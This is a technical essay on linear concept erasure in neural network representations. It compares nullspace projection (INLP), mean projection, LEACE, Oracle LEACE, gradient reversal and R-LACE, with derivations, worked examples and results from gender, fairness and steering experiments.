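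Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also propose a projection based on the Tukey median, a version of the median for many dimensions. A point's depth is the smallest number of data points on either side of any hyperplane (in two dimensions, a line) through it, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. After projecting out the difference between the two classes' Tukey medians, every linear classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of the two medians' depths.

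That guarantee is weak in high dimensions. A class of n points in d dimensions always has a point of depth at least n/(d + 1), which is 25 for 7,500 words and 300 components. The theorem therefore guarantees only 25 errors on 15,000 words. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also show that for the worst possible data no single projection can do noticeably better. They tested only mean projection, and recommend it in practice, because Tukey medians take a great deal of computation in hundreds of dimensions. A Tukey median projection also doesn't match the class means, so a logistic probe might still reduce its loss afterward.

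Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest dropping outliers before computing the means. This may well improve results on accuracy-based tests, but the full data set is no longer guaranteed to be linearly guarded.

The means also have to be estimated. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) generated data with 1,024 components in which the label depended only on the first. They estimated the mean difference from part of the data, projected it out, and trained a new probe on fresh examples. When they used 100 examples for the estimate, the probe still ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 88% of the time, where 50% is chance. With 8,000 examples, the figure fell to 57%.

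INLP works with any linear classifier and any loss, and extends easily to continuous labels. This flexibility helps less with erasure than it seems to, because making the class means equal is enough to stop linear classifiers from beating a constant prediction under any convex loss. The experimenter's ability to choose the number of rounds is more useful. In a test on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap between racial groups in a sentiment classifier's true positive rates, with little loss of accuracy. Later rounds reduced both the gap and the accuracy more sharply. They also prove that a single round changes the distance between two points by no more than the difference between their components along the removed direction, but these changes can accumulate over 35 rounds, as the neighbour counts show.

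### How many dimensions a concept has

In their 2020 paper, Ravfogel and colleagues found that new classifiers kept predicting gender from GloVe vectors round after round, and concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". That conclusion doesn't follow, because many orthogonal directions can predict a label and yet all stop covarying with it once a single direction, a, is removed. The number of rounds measures how badly the probe weights are misaligned with a. In this experiment, the labels themselves came from a single direction, the difference between "he" and "she", so one number per word determined its class.

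Ravfogel and colleagues revised their view in 2022, after R-LACE found a single direction whose removal was enough. They also reran INLP on the same word vectors and labels, and removing 20 directions did not reduce probe accuracy to chance. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' run reached chance after 14, so the number of directions needed varies even for one data set.

Jin and colleagues prove that the number of INLP rounds can change even when the information in the representation stays the same. In their example, which has the same structure as the four points, S and N are independent Gaussian variables, the label is the sign of S, and the representation is (S + tN, N) for some fixed t. For any t, subtracting t times the second coordinate from the first recovers S, and removing one direction is enough to erase the label. But INLP with least-squares probes takes one round if t = 0 and two rounds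 otherwise, with or without a ridge penalty. On the four points, subtracting the first coordinate from the second likewise reduces the number of rounds from two to one.

The extra round may have very little left to remove. After the first round, a new probe can explain only about 13% of the label's variance for t = 1, and almost none for t close to zero. Jin and colleagues therefore also tested a practical stopping rule on 4,000 examples, using an angle as the label. All 20 runs stopped after one round when t was 0 or 0.25, while every run took at least two when t was between 0.5 and 2.

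*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) takes its probes and stopping rule from *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026), which used repeated probing to estimate how many dimensions video models use to represent physical concepts. Joseph and colleagues counted about 20 dimensions for whether a video is physically possible, and between 40 and 80 for an object's direction of motion. *Causal Physics Steering* reports only two or three for physical plausibility. Its first probe was right only 70.1% of the time, so accuracy had less far to fall before reaching chance.

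Joseph and colleagues have other evidence that motion direction is spread across multiple directions in the representation. When they shifted the representation along a single probe direction, the motion direction they decoded from it stayed more than 80 degrees from the target. Shifting it along all the probe directions at once reduced the error to less than half a degree. Jin and colleagues accept this as evidence about the model's representation in its own coordinates, and object only to treating the number of rounds as a dimension.

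The number of rounds needed depends on the coordinates, because changing coordinates can change which directions are perpendicular. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, the representation had eight components, and removing two directions was enough to erase the label. A procedure that removed one direction per round needed two rounds in the original coordinates. After each of 200 changes of coordinates that stretched some directions more than others, it had to remove all eight directions. When they whitened the data first, so that every direction had the same variance, it needed two rounds every time. For a binary label, whitening makes the probe weights and the covariance direction coincide, so the first projection erases the concept.

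## How LEACE uses both the covariance direction and the probe weights

Whitening makes the probe weights and the covariance direction coincide, but a network's later layers take representations in the original coordinates. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) therefore whitens the representations, removes the shared direction, and undoes the whitening. In the original coordinates, where the two vectors differ, LEACE uses the probe weights w to measure how much of the concept an input contains, and subtracts that amount along the covariance direction a.

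### The smallest edit that erases

*LEACE* starts from an optimisation problem. Among edits of the form Px + c, LEACE is the one that solves

minimise E|Px + c − x|² subject to Cov(Px + c, z) = 0.

LEACE minimises the edit size subject to Pa = 0, the condition for linear guardedness. Moving the overall mean μ would increase the edit size without helping erasure, so the best constant c leaves μ unchanged.

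Mean projection also satisfies Pa = 0. It is an orthogonal projection, and earlier work favoured orthogonal projections because they move each point to the nearest point of a given hyperplane. But the constraint Pa = 0 lets P project onto any hyperplane that doesn't contain the direction a.

In the four-point example, this freedom halves the edit size. The second coordinate is the first plus the label. Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which gives an edit size of 2. Copying the first coordinate into the second is a smaller edit, because the two differ only by the label. It sends the points to (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1). Each point moves by one unit, so the edit size is 1. Each position again holds one point of each class, so the label is erased.

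The same happens with the tilted clouds from the brain-imaging literature. Mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which gives an edit size of 3.27. LEACE uses the tilt to rebuild part of the first coordinate from the second. It replaces the first coordinate with −2 times the second, which reduces the edit size to 2.67.

Rebuilding a coordinate in this way adds no information, because it only copies a value that mean projection also keeps. LEACE and mean projection keep exactly the same linear information, so an unregularised linear classifier trained from scratch would do equally well on either. The difference matters for a network whose later layers are already fixed, because those layers learned from representations in which the two coordinates rise and fall together. Among the four points, those with a first coordinate of 1 have an average second coordinate of 1, which is the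 value LEACE fills in.

### Whiten, project, undo

LEACE finds this edit in three steps:

1. Subtract μ and multiply by the whitening matrix W = Σ^(−1/2), the inverse of the square root of the feature covariance. The components are now uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
2. Project out the whitened covariance direction, Wa, with an ordinary orthogonal projection.
3. Multiply by W⁻¹ to undo the whitening, and add μ back.

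(If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place, and LEACE leaves directions without any variance alone.)

For the four points, W is the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 2), divided by √5. It turns the slanted parallelogram of points into a square:

| Original point | Label | Whitened | After projecting out Wa | After undoing the whitening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | +1 | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
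| (1, 0) | −1 | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |

LEACE whitens the data because it has to rebuild the representation after removing the component along Wa. In whitened coordinates, that component is uncorrelated with the part LEACE keeps, so that part cannot help predict it linearly, and the best replacement is its average. An orthogonal projection of centred data makes this replacement by setting the component to zero. The original components are mixtures of the whitened ones, so step 3 restores the part of each original component that did not depend on Wa.

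*LEACE* proves that the resulting edit minimises the mean squared change to each component separately. It is therefore still the smallest edit if some components count for more than others, or if one measures distances in whitened units.

Feucht lists three ways to whiten a data set, two of which differ only by a final rotation, and notes that LEACE uses the symmetric square root. Any of the three would give the same edit, since step 3 reverses whatever rotation step 1 adds. To illustrate the effect of whitening, Feucht uses gender as the direction to remove and income as a direction correlated with it. A plain projection would destroy much of the variation in income, and whitening first reduces this loss. Feucht adds that the method doesn't depend on the surviving direction meaning anything, and is designed only to move the points as little as possible.

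### Two vectors in one formula

*LEACE* states the result with matrices, for any number of classes. For a binary label, it simplifies to a formula with two vectors. The derivation starts from the published formula, which in this case reads

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ · (Wa)(Wa)ᵀ / ((Wa)ᵀ(Wa)) · W(x − μ).

The factor on the left simplifies at once, because W⁻¹ cancels W:

W⁻¹(Wa) = a.

On the right, W is symmetric and WW = Σ⁻¹, so

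(Wa)ᵀW = aᵀWW = aᵀΣ⁻¹ = wᵀ,

which is the weight vector of the least-squares probe. The denominator contains the same product:

(Wa)ᵀ(Wa) = aᵀΣ⁻¹a = wᵀa.

Putting the three together gives

r(x) = x − a · wᵀ(x − μ)/(wᵀa).

*Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent form of LEACE and checks it against the three-step version.

The term wᵀ(x − μ) is the probe's score for x minus its average score. LEACE divides this term by wᵀa, multiplies a by the result, and subtracts the product from x. On the four points, the score x₂ − x₁ equals the label and wᵀa = 1, so LEACE subtracts the label from the second coordinate.

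The formula also connects LEACE to nullspace projection. In whitened coordinates, the feature covariance is the identity matrix, so the least-squares weights equal the covariance direction, Wa. Step 2 of LEACE is therefore a single nullspace projection of a least-squares probe. Undoing the whitening turns this projection into the LEACE edit.

In the original coordinates, three edits combine the two vectors differently:

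| Edit | Moves points along | Hyperplane reached | Edit size, four points | Edit size, tilted clouds | Erases the label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nullspace projection | w | perpendicular to w | 0.5 | 0.53 | no |
| Mean projection | a | perpendicular to a | 2 | 3.27 | yes |
| LEACE | a | perpendicular to w | 1 | 2.67 | yes |

Nullspace projection and LEACE move every point onto the same hyperplane here, so after either edit the old probe gives every input the same score. Nullspace projection moves each point along w, the shortest path to the hyperplane, and the two class means land in different places. LEACE moves each point along a, which is also the direction of the line between the class means, so both means land on the same spot. Each point moves 1/cos θ times as far under LEACE, where θ is the angle between w and a. For the tilted clouds, θ is 63 degrees, so every point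 moves 2.2 times as far.

### What the probe weights contribute

The erasure itself doesn't depend on the probe. Take any vector v that isn't perpendicular to a, and use it in place of w:

x − a · vᵀ(x − μ)/(vᵀa).

Applied to a, the matrix in this edit gives a − a = 0, so the edit erases the concept whatever v is. Choosing v = a gives mean projection, apart from a constant. The weights of a logistic probe would work too. Only the edit size changes, and it comes to

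p(1 − p)|μ₁ − μ₀|²/ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the score v·x and the label. A more accurate score gives a smaller edit. No linear score correlates better with the label than the least-squares one, so v = w is the best choice.

For the tilted clouds, the numerator is 2.25. The least-squares score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, so LEACE's edit size is 2.67. Mean projection measures the concept using only the first coordinate, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, so its edit size is 3.27.

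The noise-cancelling part of the probe weights makes w a poor direction to delete. But LEACE uses the same weights only to set how far each point moves, and cancelling noise helps there. A mean projection, by contrast, moves a point a long way whenever it lies far out along a, even for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Using both vectors also removes the dependence on units. Rescaling a coordinate changes a and w by opposite factors, so the score wᵀ(x − μ) stays the same, and LEACE makes the same edit in the new units. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that repeated erasure gives matching results in all coordinate systems if the feature covariance defines which directions count as perpendicular. They confirmed this on features from V-JEPA 2, a video model, where strongly distorting the coordinates changed the probes' predictions by no more than about two parts in a million.

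This property is a reason to prefer LEACE when the coordinates are arbitrary. It doesn't prove that the network represents meaning in whitened geometry, and Jin and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Other measures of angle have the same property if one converts them along with the coordinates.

### Using the true label

LEACE needs labels only for fitting. Afterwards it edits new inputs without knowing their labels, since the probe's score stands in for the label. If the true label of every input is available, the score is unnecessary. An appendix to *LEACE* derives this variant, called Oracle LEACE, and a blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, simplifies it for binary labels:

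x − (z − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

With balanced classes, this moves every member of one class half the mean difference one way, and every member of the other class half the mean difference the other way. Since a = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), we can also write the edit as

x − a · (z − p)/(p(1 − p)),

which is the LEACE formula with z in place of the score. The denominator wᵀa is the covariance of the score with the label, and p(1 − p) is the covariance of the label with itself.

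The oracle's edit size is p(1 − p)|μ₁ − μ₀|², which is the earlier expression with the correlation ρ set to 1. For the tilted clouds, the oracle's edit size is 2.25 and LEACE's is 2.67. On the four points both are 1, because the probe predicts every label perfectly. In general, not knowing the labels multiplies the edit size by 1/ρ², which is large for concepts that a linear probe can barely detect.

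Another way to get the oracle edit is to reverse the probing problem and predict the representation from the label by least squares, then add the overall mean to the prediction errors. These errors have zero covariance with the label by construction.

EleutherAI warns at the top of its post that Oracle LEACE can add new information about the label to the representation, because the edit depends on the label. For example, one class might contain the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the other 0, 4, 4 and 4. A classifier that sees only the numbers can get at most six of the eight right. The class means are 1 and 3, so the oracle adds 1 to each number in the first class and subtracts 1 from each number in the second. This gives 1, 1, 1 and 5 in the first class and −1, 3, 3 and 3 in the second. The means are now equal and linear guardedness holds, but no number occurs in both classes, so a nonlinear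 classifier can get all eight right.

In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited by Oracle LEACE often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The post recommends the oracle only for editing the activations of a network that has finished training, because that network can no longer adapt to these traces. Ordinary LEACE can't cause this problem, because its output depends only on x and so can't contain more information about the label than x does.

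### When whitening changes nothing

Many researchers who steer generative models (change a model's activations while it runs) remove a concept by projecting out the difference of class means without whitening. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that this is exactly LEACE if the representations have mean zero and identity covariance. In the two-vector formula, Σ = I makes w equal to a, and μ drops out because it is zero.

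The covariance condition is stricter than necessary, since w only has to be parallel to a. But the condition on the mean matters in practice, because a plain projection sets the component along a to zero for every input. In a real network, zero may be far from the component's normal values, as Karvonen and Marks found with their résumé-screening models. LEACE avoids this problem by preserving the overall mean.

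Gaintseva and colleagues also tested how much whitening matters in trained models, although their main experiments switched concepts instead of erasing them. Switching subtracts twice as much as erasure does, which reverses the sign of the covariance with the label and makes inputs with one concept resemble inputs with the other. They used this method to turn horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator, with and without whitening. A score for how horse-like the images were fell by about the same amount in both cases, from 71.0 to 52.1 without whitening and to 51.2 with it.

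The side effects differed. To measure them, Gaintseva and colleagues generated images of unrelated subjects and computed how far the edit had shifted them, using the Fréchet inception distance (higher means a larger shift):

| Subject | Without whitening | With whitening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cow | 42.7 | 25.2 |
| Pig | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Dog | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| Legislator | 24.6 | 28.2 |

Whitening helped most for cows and made results slightly worse for legislators. The two-vector formula suggests a reason. Both edits move a representation along the mean difference, but the unwhitened edit sets the distance from the representation's component along that same direction. An image of a cow probably has a large component there because cows look like horses. The whitened edit instead sets the distance from a score whose weights can discount features that vary for other reasons.

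The gap was larger in a language model. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to switch Llama-2-7B-chat from toxic to helpful text at five times the standard erasure strength. Without whitening, the model's score for writing about unrelated concepts, such as mathematics and politeness, fell from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. With whitening, it was 8.47. Toxicity changed little in either version, going from 0.371 to 0.380 without whitening and to 0.346 with it.

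### Gender in biographies

The main test of erasure in *LEACE* (2023) used BERT, a language model from 2018, and short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. BERT turned each biography into one vector, taken from its last layer, and LEACE removed gender from these vectors.

Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, although LEACE removed only one dimension. INLP and R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) removed between 1 and 100 dimensions in the same comparison. R-LACE brought accuracy close to chance with a small edit, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster because it computes its answer directly instead of step by step.

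A classifier then predicts profession from the same vectors. Bias is measured as the gap in true-positive rates between women and men, for example how much more often the classifier correctly classifies female nurses than male nurses. The root mean square of the gaps for all professions gives a single measure of bias.

| | Accuracy on profession | Gap in true-positive rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
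| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The erasure cut the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. So the classifier had been relying on gender, or on things correlated with it, and LEACE removed much of that information.

Refitting undid about two thirds of the improvement. The paper is somewhat unclear about how the first classifier was trained, but the contrast makes most sense if it was trained before the erasure. Refitting on the edited vectors could then produce new ways to predict profession, some of which again worked better for one gender in a given profession.

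This is compatible with perfect erasure. Linear guardedness makes the average score across all women equal to the average across all men, but the gap compares women and men within one profession, where the averages may differ. A fairness guarantee based on LEACE therefore covers less than one might infer from the gender probe's chance-level accuracy, particularly if someone retrains the classifier later.

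### Growing vectors

LEACE takes little compute and its edits are small, so one can apply it at every layer of a network. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. The edits have to be fitted from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the representations that reach the next layer.

In early experiments with scrubbing, the representations at certain layers of some models sometimes grew in length until the output was not a number (NaN). Mean projection never caused this, because an orthogonal projection can't lengthen a vector. LEACE can lengthen a vector. On the four points, for example, it moves (1, 0) to (1, 1), which increases the length from 1 to about 1.41.

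The remedy mixes the two methods. After fitting the LEACE matrix P, one computes the total variance of the edited representations. If it exceeds the original total, one replaces P by

αP + (1 − α)Q,

where Q is the matrix for mean projection (or its equivalent for several classes), and chooses α so that the total variance is the same as before. Both matrices send a to zero, so the mixture does too, and the concept stays erased. The edit size is never larger than that of mean projection alone. This stopped the growth in practice.

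With an exact Σ, the total variance must fall by exactly the edit size, because the part that LEACE subtracts is uncorrelated with the part it keeps. On the four points, it falls from 3 to 2. The increases found in the check presumably came from numerical errors. Whitening divides by the standard deviation along each axis, so if some axes have almost no variance, tiny errors in Σ become large ones in W.

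### Fitting LEACE on few examples

In practice, μ, a and Σ must be estimated from a sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that linear guardedness then holds for that sample but not necessarily for new data. They also warn against checking the erasure with a logistic probe trained to its optimum on the fitting sample. Such a probe gives every edited input the same score by construction, so its failure doesn't show whether guardedness holds for new inputs.

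LEACE maps the estimated covariance direction a to zero whatever the estimate of Σ is, so an error in Σ only makes the score worse and the edit larger. A small error in a leaves part of the true class difference in new data. Aimoldin and colleagues conclude that mean projection and LEACE, fitted on the same balanced sample, leave the same amount of the class difference in new data, relative to the spread of the edited points. This holds even if there are too few examples for the estimate of Σ to have an inverse.

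They also calculate how much is left. Suppose the points in each class spread out equally in all d directions, and the class means are θ standard deviations apart. With n examples of each class, the surviving share of the squared distance between the means is about

d/(d + nθ²/2).

Removing half of the squared distance between the class means takes about 4,600 examples per class when the representation has 2,304 components and the means are one standard deviation apart. A probe can detect that the classes differ with far fewer examples, so it can find a concept even when there are too few data to erase it.

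For the 1,024-component simulation by Jin and colleagues, the formula implies that about 94% of the squared distance remains after fitting on 100 examples, and 17% after fitting on 8,000. This is consistent with how much better fresh probes performed after fitting on 100 examples.

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied LEACE to V-JEPA 2's features for photographs of hands, labeled by whether a hand was touching something. After they fitted LEACE on 100 examples, a newly trained probe still ranked a positive example above a negative one 88% of the time. With 6,000 examples, it did so 65% of the time, still well above the 50% expected from complete erasure.

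Examples that resemble each other help less. Aimoldin and colleagues tried to erase the difference between two brain-wave devices, using sleep recordings from people who wore both at once. Fitting on 128 half-minute stretches from one person left 69% of the squared difference in recordings from new people. Fitting on four people left about half, and fitting on 32 left 12.5%. For text, the equivalent mistake would be to take thousands of sentences from a handful of documents.

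Small samples also make w and a point in different directions when they should be parallel. In a simulation with 32 components and 32 pairs of examples, Aimoldin and colleagues spread the points equally in all directions, so the true probe weights and the true covariance direction were parallel. One round of INLP left 69% of the squared difference in new data, compared with 50% for mean projection. The probe weights depend on estimates of both Σ and a, and the extra noise from estimating Σ turns them away from the true direction.

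With fewer examples than components, a least-squares probe can usually fit every training label exactly. When it does, LEACE makes the same edit as Oracle LEACE on those examples. The probe's score is much less reliable on new inputs, so LEACE subtracts the wrong amount of a from many of them.

A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate of Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix. The vector w in the formula then becomes the weights of a ridge probe, and LEACE moves towards mean projection. On the four points, a ridge penalty of λ puts x₁/(1 + λ) in the second coordinate instead of x₁. The edit size is 1.25 for λ = 1 and 1.81 for λ = 9, and approaches 2 as λ grows. The concept stays erased on the fitting sample for every λ. But shrinkage doesn't improve the estimate of a, and it makes the edit depend on the coordinates again, as Jin and colleagues note.

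Extra data for estimating Σ are often easy to get because they don't need labels. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 examples to estimate the covariances with their concepts and 50,000 to estimate Σ. The larger sample gives a more accurate score and so a smaller edit. How much of a concept remains in new inputs still depends on the 1,000 labeled examples.

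## Adversarial erasure and the direction it finds

LEACE computes its edit from the covariance direction a and the feature covariance Σ. Adversarial erasure computes neither a nor Σ, but trains a probe to predict the label while training a second component to make the probe fail. In gradient reversal, the second component is the network itself, whose parameters change until the probe can't predict the label from the network's representations. R-LACE keeps the network fixed and trains only a projection of its representations. Researchers call both methods adversarial, but their results have been very different.

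### Training a network against a probe

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced gradient reversal to help image classifiers work on new kinds of data. For a classifier trained on synthetic images to work on photographs, for example, its representations should not depend on where an image came from. The same technique can suppress information about gender or race, and it is still in use. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, used adversarial training to predict the age of mice from gene activity while suppressing attributes such as tissue type.

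The network has an encoder, which produces the representation x, and a classifier for the main task. A probe, called the adversary, predicts the label z from x. The classifier and the adversary train in the usual way, each reducing its own loss. The encoder's parameters φ change by

φ ← φ − η(∂L_task/∂φ − λ·∂L_adversary/∂φ),

where η is the step size and λ sets how much the adversary counts. The second minus sign makes the encoder increase the adversary's loss. In practice, programmers insert a layer between the encoder and the adversary that passes x on unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ.

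For a logistic adversary with weights v, the derivative of the loss with respect to the representation x is (q − z)v, where q is the predicted probability that the label z is 1. The reversed gradient therefore pushes every representation along v, lowering the scores of inputs with label 1 and raising the others. Like a nullspace projection, it acts only along the current probe's weights. It affects other directions that predict the label only once the adversary starts to use them.

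Ganin and Lempitsky note that the adversary's loss measures the remaining difference between the groups only if the adversary is optimal. During training it usually isn't, because the encoder keeps changing, so an adversary at chance may just be out of date. For example, if the classes sit at 1 and −1 on a line and an update swaps them, the old adversary gets every input wrong, even though a new one could classify them all correctly.

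Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. Their networks predicted either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new probe, the attacker, with the same architecture as the adversary. In the race and sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the attacker's was 56.0% on the same data. The attacker beat chance (50%) in all four experiments:

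| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, with adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Larger adversaries and higher values of λ helped in some cases but never removed the leak completely. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% on race and sentiment, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the encoder had not fully removed the information even from its own training examples, on which attackers reached 58% to 64%.

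A follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva et al., 2019), weakens part of this evidence. Barrett and colleagues repeated the gender and age experiments, then tested the attackers on new tweets, blogs and reviews. Most then performed at about chance, even when the encoder had been trained without an adversary, so much of what the attackers had found was specific to the original sample. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and they accept Elazar and Goldberg's main point that adversarial training doesn't always remove an attribute.

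The failure was much larger in the R-LACE paper, where Ravfogel and colleagues tried gradient reversal as a baseline. They trained BERT to predict professions from biographies, with an adversary predicting gender. The adversary's accuracy ended below 55%, which many researchers would have taken as success. New probes recovered gender with 99.2% accuracy when the adversary was linear and 99.6% when it had a hidden layer, compared with 96.9% when there was no adversary. The gap in true-positive rates between women and men did not shrink either. The linear adversary was very far from optimal, since a new linear probe reached 99% accuracy on the same representations.

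### A game between a probe and a projection

R-LACE avoids the moving encoder by fixing the representations and limiting the eraser to an orthogonal projection P that deletes k directions. The experimenter chooses k. The problem is then a game with the loss as the score:

min over v, max over P, of the sum of L(v·Px, z) over all inputs.

The probe weights v make the loss as small as possible, and P makes it as large as possible.

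For squared error, Ravfogel and colleagues solved the game exactly. They put the representations in the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. If both are centred and there are N inputs, XᵀX is NΣ and Xᵀy is Na. The solution deletes Xᵀy, the covariance direction. To see why, suppose P is any projection. The best weights for predicting the labels from the projected data are

v = (PXᵀXP)⁺PXᵀy,

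where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. If P deletes Xᵀy, the right-hand side is zero, so the best probe ignores its input and its mean squared error is the variance of the label. No projection can push the error of a retrained probe any higher, because the probe can always set v to zero.

INLP instead starts by finding the best probe for the unedited data and projecting out its weights, w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = Σ⁻¹a (the factors of N cancel). These weights minimise the probe's error before the projection, but erasure depends on how well another probe could do afterwards.

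The four points used earlier show the difference. The label's variance is 1, and each row gives the error of the best probe after deleting one direction:

| Direction deleted | Squared error of the best new probe |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0), the first coordinate | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1), the probe weights w | 0.8 |
| (0, 1), the covariance direction a | 1 |

Deleting a raises even the original probe's error more than deleting the probe's own weights, w. That probe computes x₂ − x₁. Deleting w makes its output zero, for an error of 1. Deleting a removes x₂ and leaves −x₁, the noise correction without the signal it was meant to correct, for an error of 2. The worst deletion for this probe gives an error of 2.19 and lies only about 10 degrees from a. After that deletion, a new probe can reduce the error by only 2% compared with a constant guess. So a projection trained against an ordinary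 least-squares probe gets close to a in a single round here, whereas after INLP's first round a new probe can still reduce the error to 0.8.

Ravfogel's original attempt to prove INLP optimal failed because the direction that best predicts a label is not always the most damaging one to delete.

### Relaxing the projection

Ravfogel and colleagues found no formula for the logistic game, so they trained the probe and the projection P by gradient steps. But an ordinary gradient step on P doesn't generally produce another projection. Even the average of two projections usually isn't a projection. For example, if one projection deletes the first coordinate of a plane and the other deletes the second, their average halves both coordinates.

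The R in R-LACE stands for "relaxed", because the method allows all such averages during training. An orthogonal projection of D-dimensional data that deletes k directions is a symmetric matrix with k eigenvalues of 0 and D − k of 1. The relaxed set, called the Fantope, contains every symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to D − k. (The paper prints the sum as k, which would describe matrices that keep k directions.)

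Each round of training has three parts:

1. Hold P fixed and move v a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. Hold v fixed and move P a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Replace P by the nearest matrix in the relaxed set. This means subtracting the same number from every eigenvalue and cutting off the results at 0 and 1, with the number chosen so that the sum is right.

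At the end, the algorithm keeps the D − k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and deletes the rest, which gives a true projection.

The score v·Px is linear in P, so a convex loss is also convex in P, and steps that increase it can end at a local maximum. The paper describes the relaxed game as concave in P, which would make it a standard problem with well-understood solutions, but this can't be right in general. For a fixed probe, a convex loss reaches its maximum over the relaxed set at a true projection, so rounding P's eigenvalues should lose little. In a run on GloVe with k = 6, the eigenvalues were all close to 0 or 1.

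Training did not converge smoothly, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested the projection repeatedly. In the GloVe experiments, they paused after every 1,000 batches, froze P and trained a probe on the projected data until it converged. They kept the P whose probe had the highest loss. People who use gradient reversal usually skip this step and evaluate the encoder against an adversary that may be out of date.

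In GloVe embeddings, deleting the single direction that R-LACE found for hiding gender also weakened stereotyped associations more than deleting one INLP direction did. In a test of whether male names are closer to mathematics and female names to art, the effect size fell from 1.57 to 0.80 with R-LACE and to 1.10 with INLP. Agreement with human similarity ratings hardly changed in either case.

Ravfogel and colleagues also applied the method to the raw pixels of small photographs of faces. Deleting a single direction brought the accuracy of linear classifiers to within a percentage point of always guessing the majority class, for attributes such as glasses and smiles. For glasses, the projection added something like sunglasses to every face. This makes sense if the deleted direction is close to a, which in pixel space is the image you get by subtracting the average face without glasses from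 the average face with them.

### One direction or a hundred

The clearest comparison with INLP uses the biographies data set. Ravfogel and colleagues took BERT's last-layer vectors without fine-tuning the model, reduced them to 300 components and fitted both methods. They then trained a new gender probe and refitted the profession classifier:

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates |
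| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |

R-LACE reduced gender prediction to chance by removing one direction, as LEACE later did. Chance here is 53.5%, the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. One round of INLP had almost no effect. A hundred rounds reached chance, but by then INLP had removed a third of the components and profession accuracy had dropped by seven points.

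Deleting 100 directions with R-LACE lowered profession accuracy by less than two points, so the number of directions doesn't explain all of INLP's loss. INLP chooses each direction because it predicts gender, and many of those directions probably also help predict professions. The damage also depends on the model. In a version of BERT fine-tuned on professions, 100 rounds of INLP lowered profession accuracy only from 85.1% to 85.0%.

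The methods differ much less clearly in how much they reduce the gap in true-positive rates. Removing INLP's hundred directions reduced the gap slightly more than removing R-LACE's single direction, although gender accuracy was similar. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the link between predicting gender and this measure of bias is not clear-cut.

### Why the adversary arrives at the covariance direction

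The logistic game does have an exact solution when k = 1, although nobody had pointed to it in the R-LACE paper. The loss of the best new probe can't exceed that of the best constant guess, and by the theorem in *LEACE* it reaches that limit exactly when Pa = 0. With one direction to delete, the solution is therefore mean projection. (The probe needs a constant term for this argument, unless the classes are balanced.)

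R-LACE doesn't compute the covariance a explicitly, but a appears in the gradient of its probe. A logistic probe that starts from the best constant guess takes its first step along Pa, which lowers the loss unless Pa is zero. A projection must therefore remove a completely to stop every new probe from improving on that guess. Shrinking a isn't enough, because a probe can compensate with larger weights.

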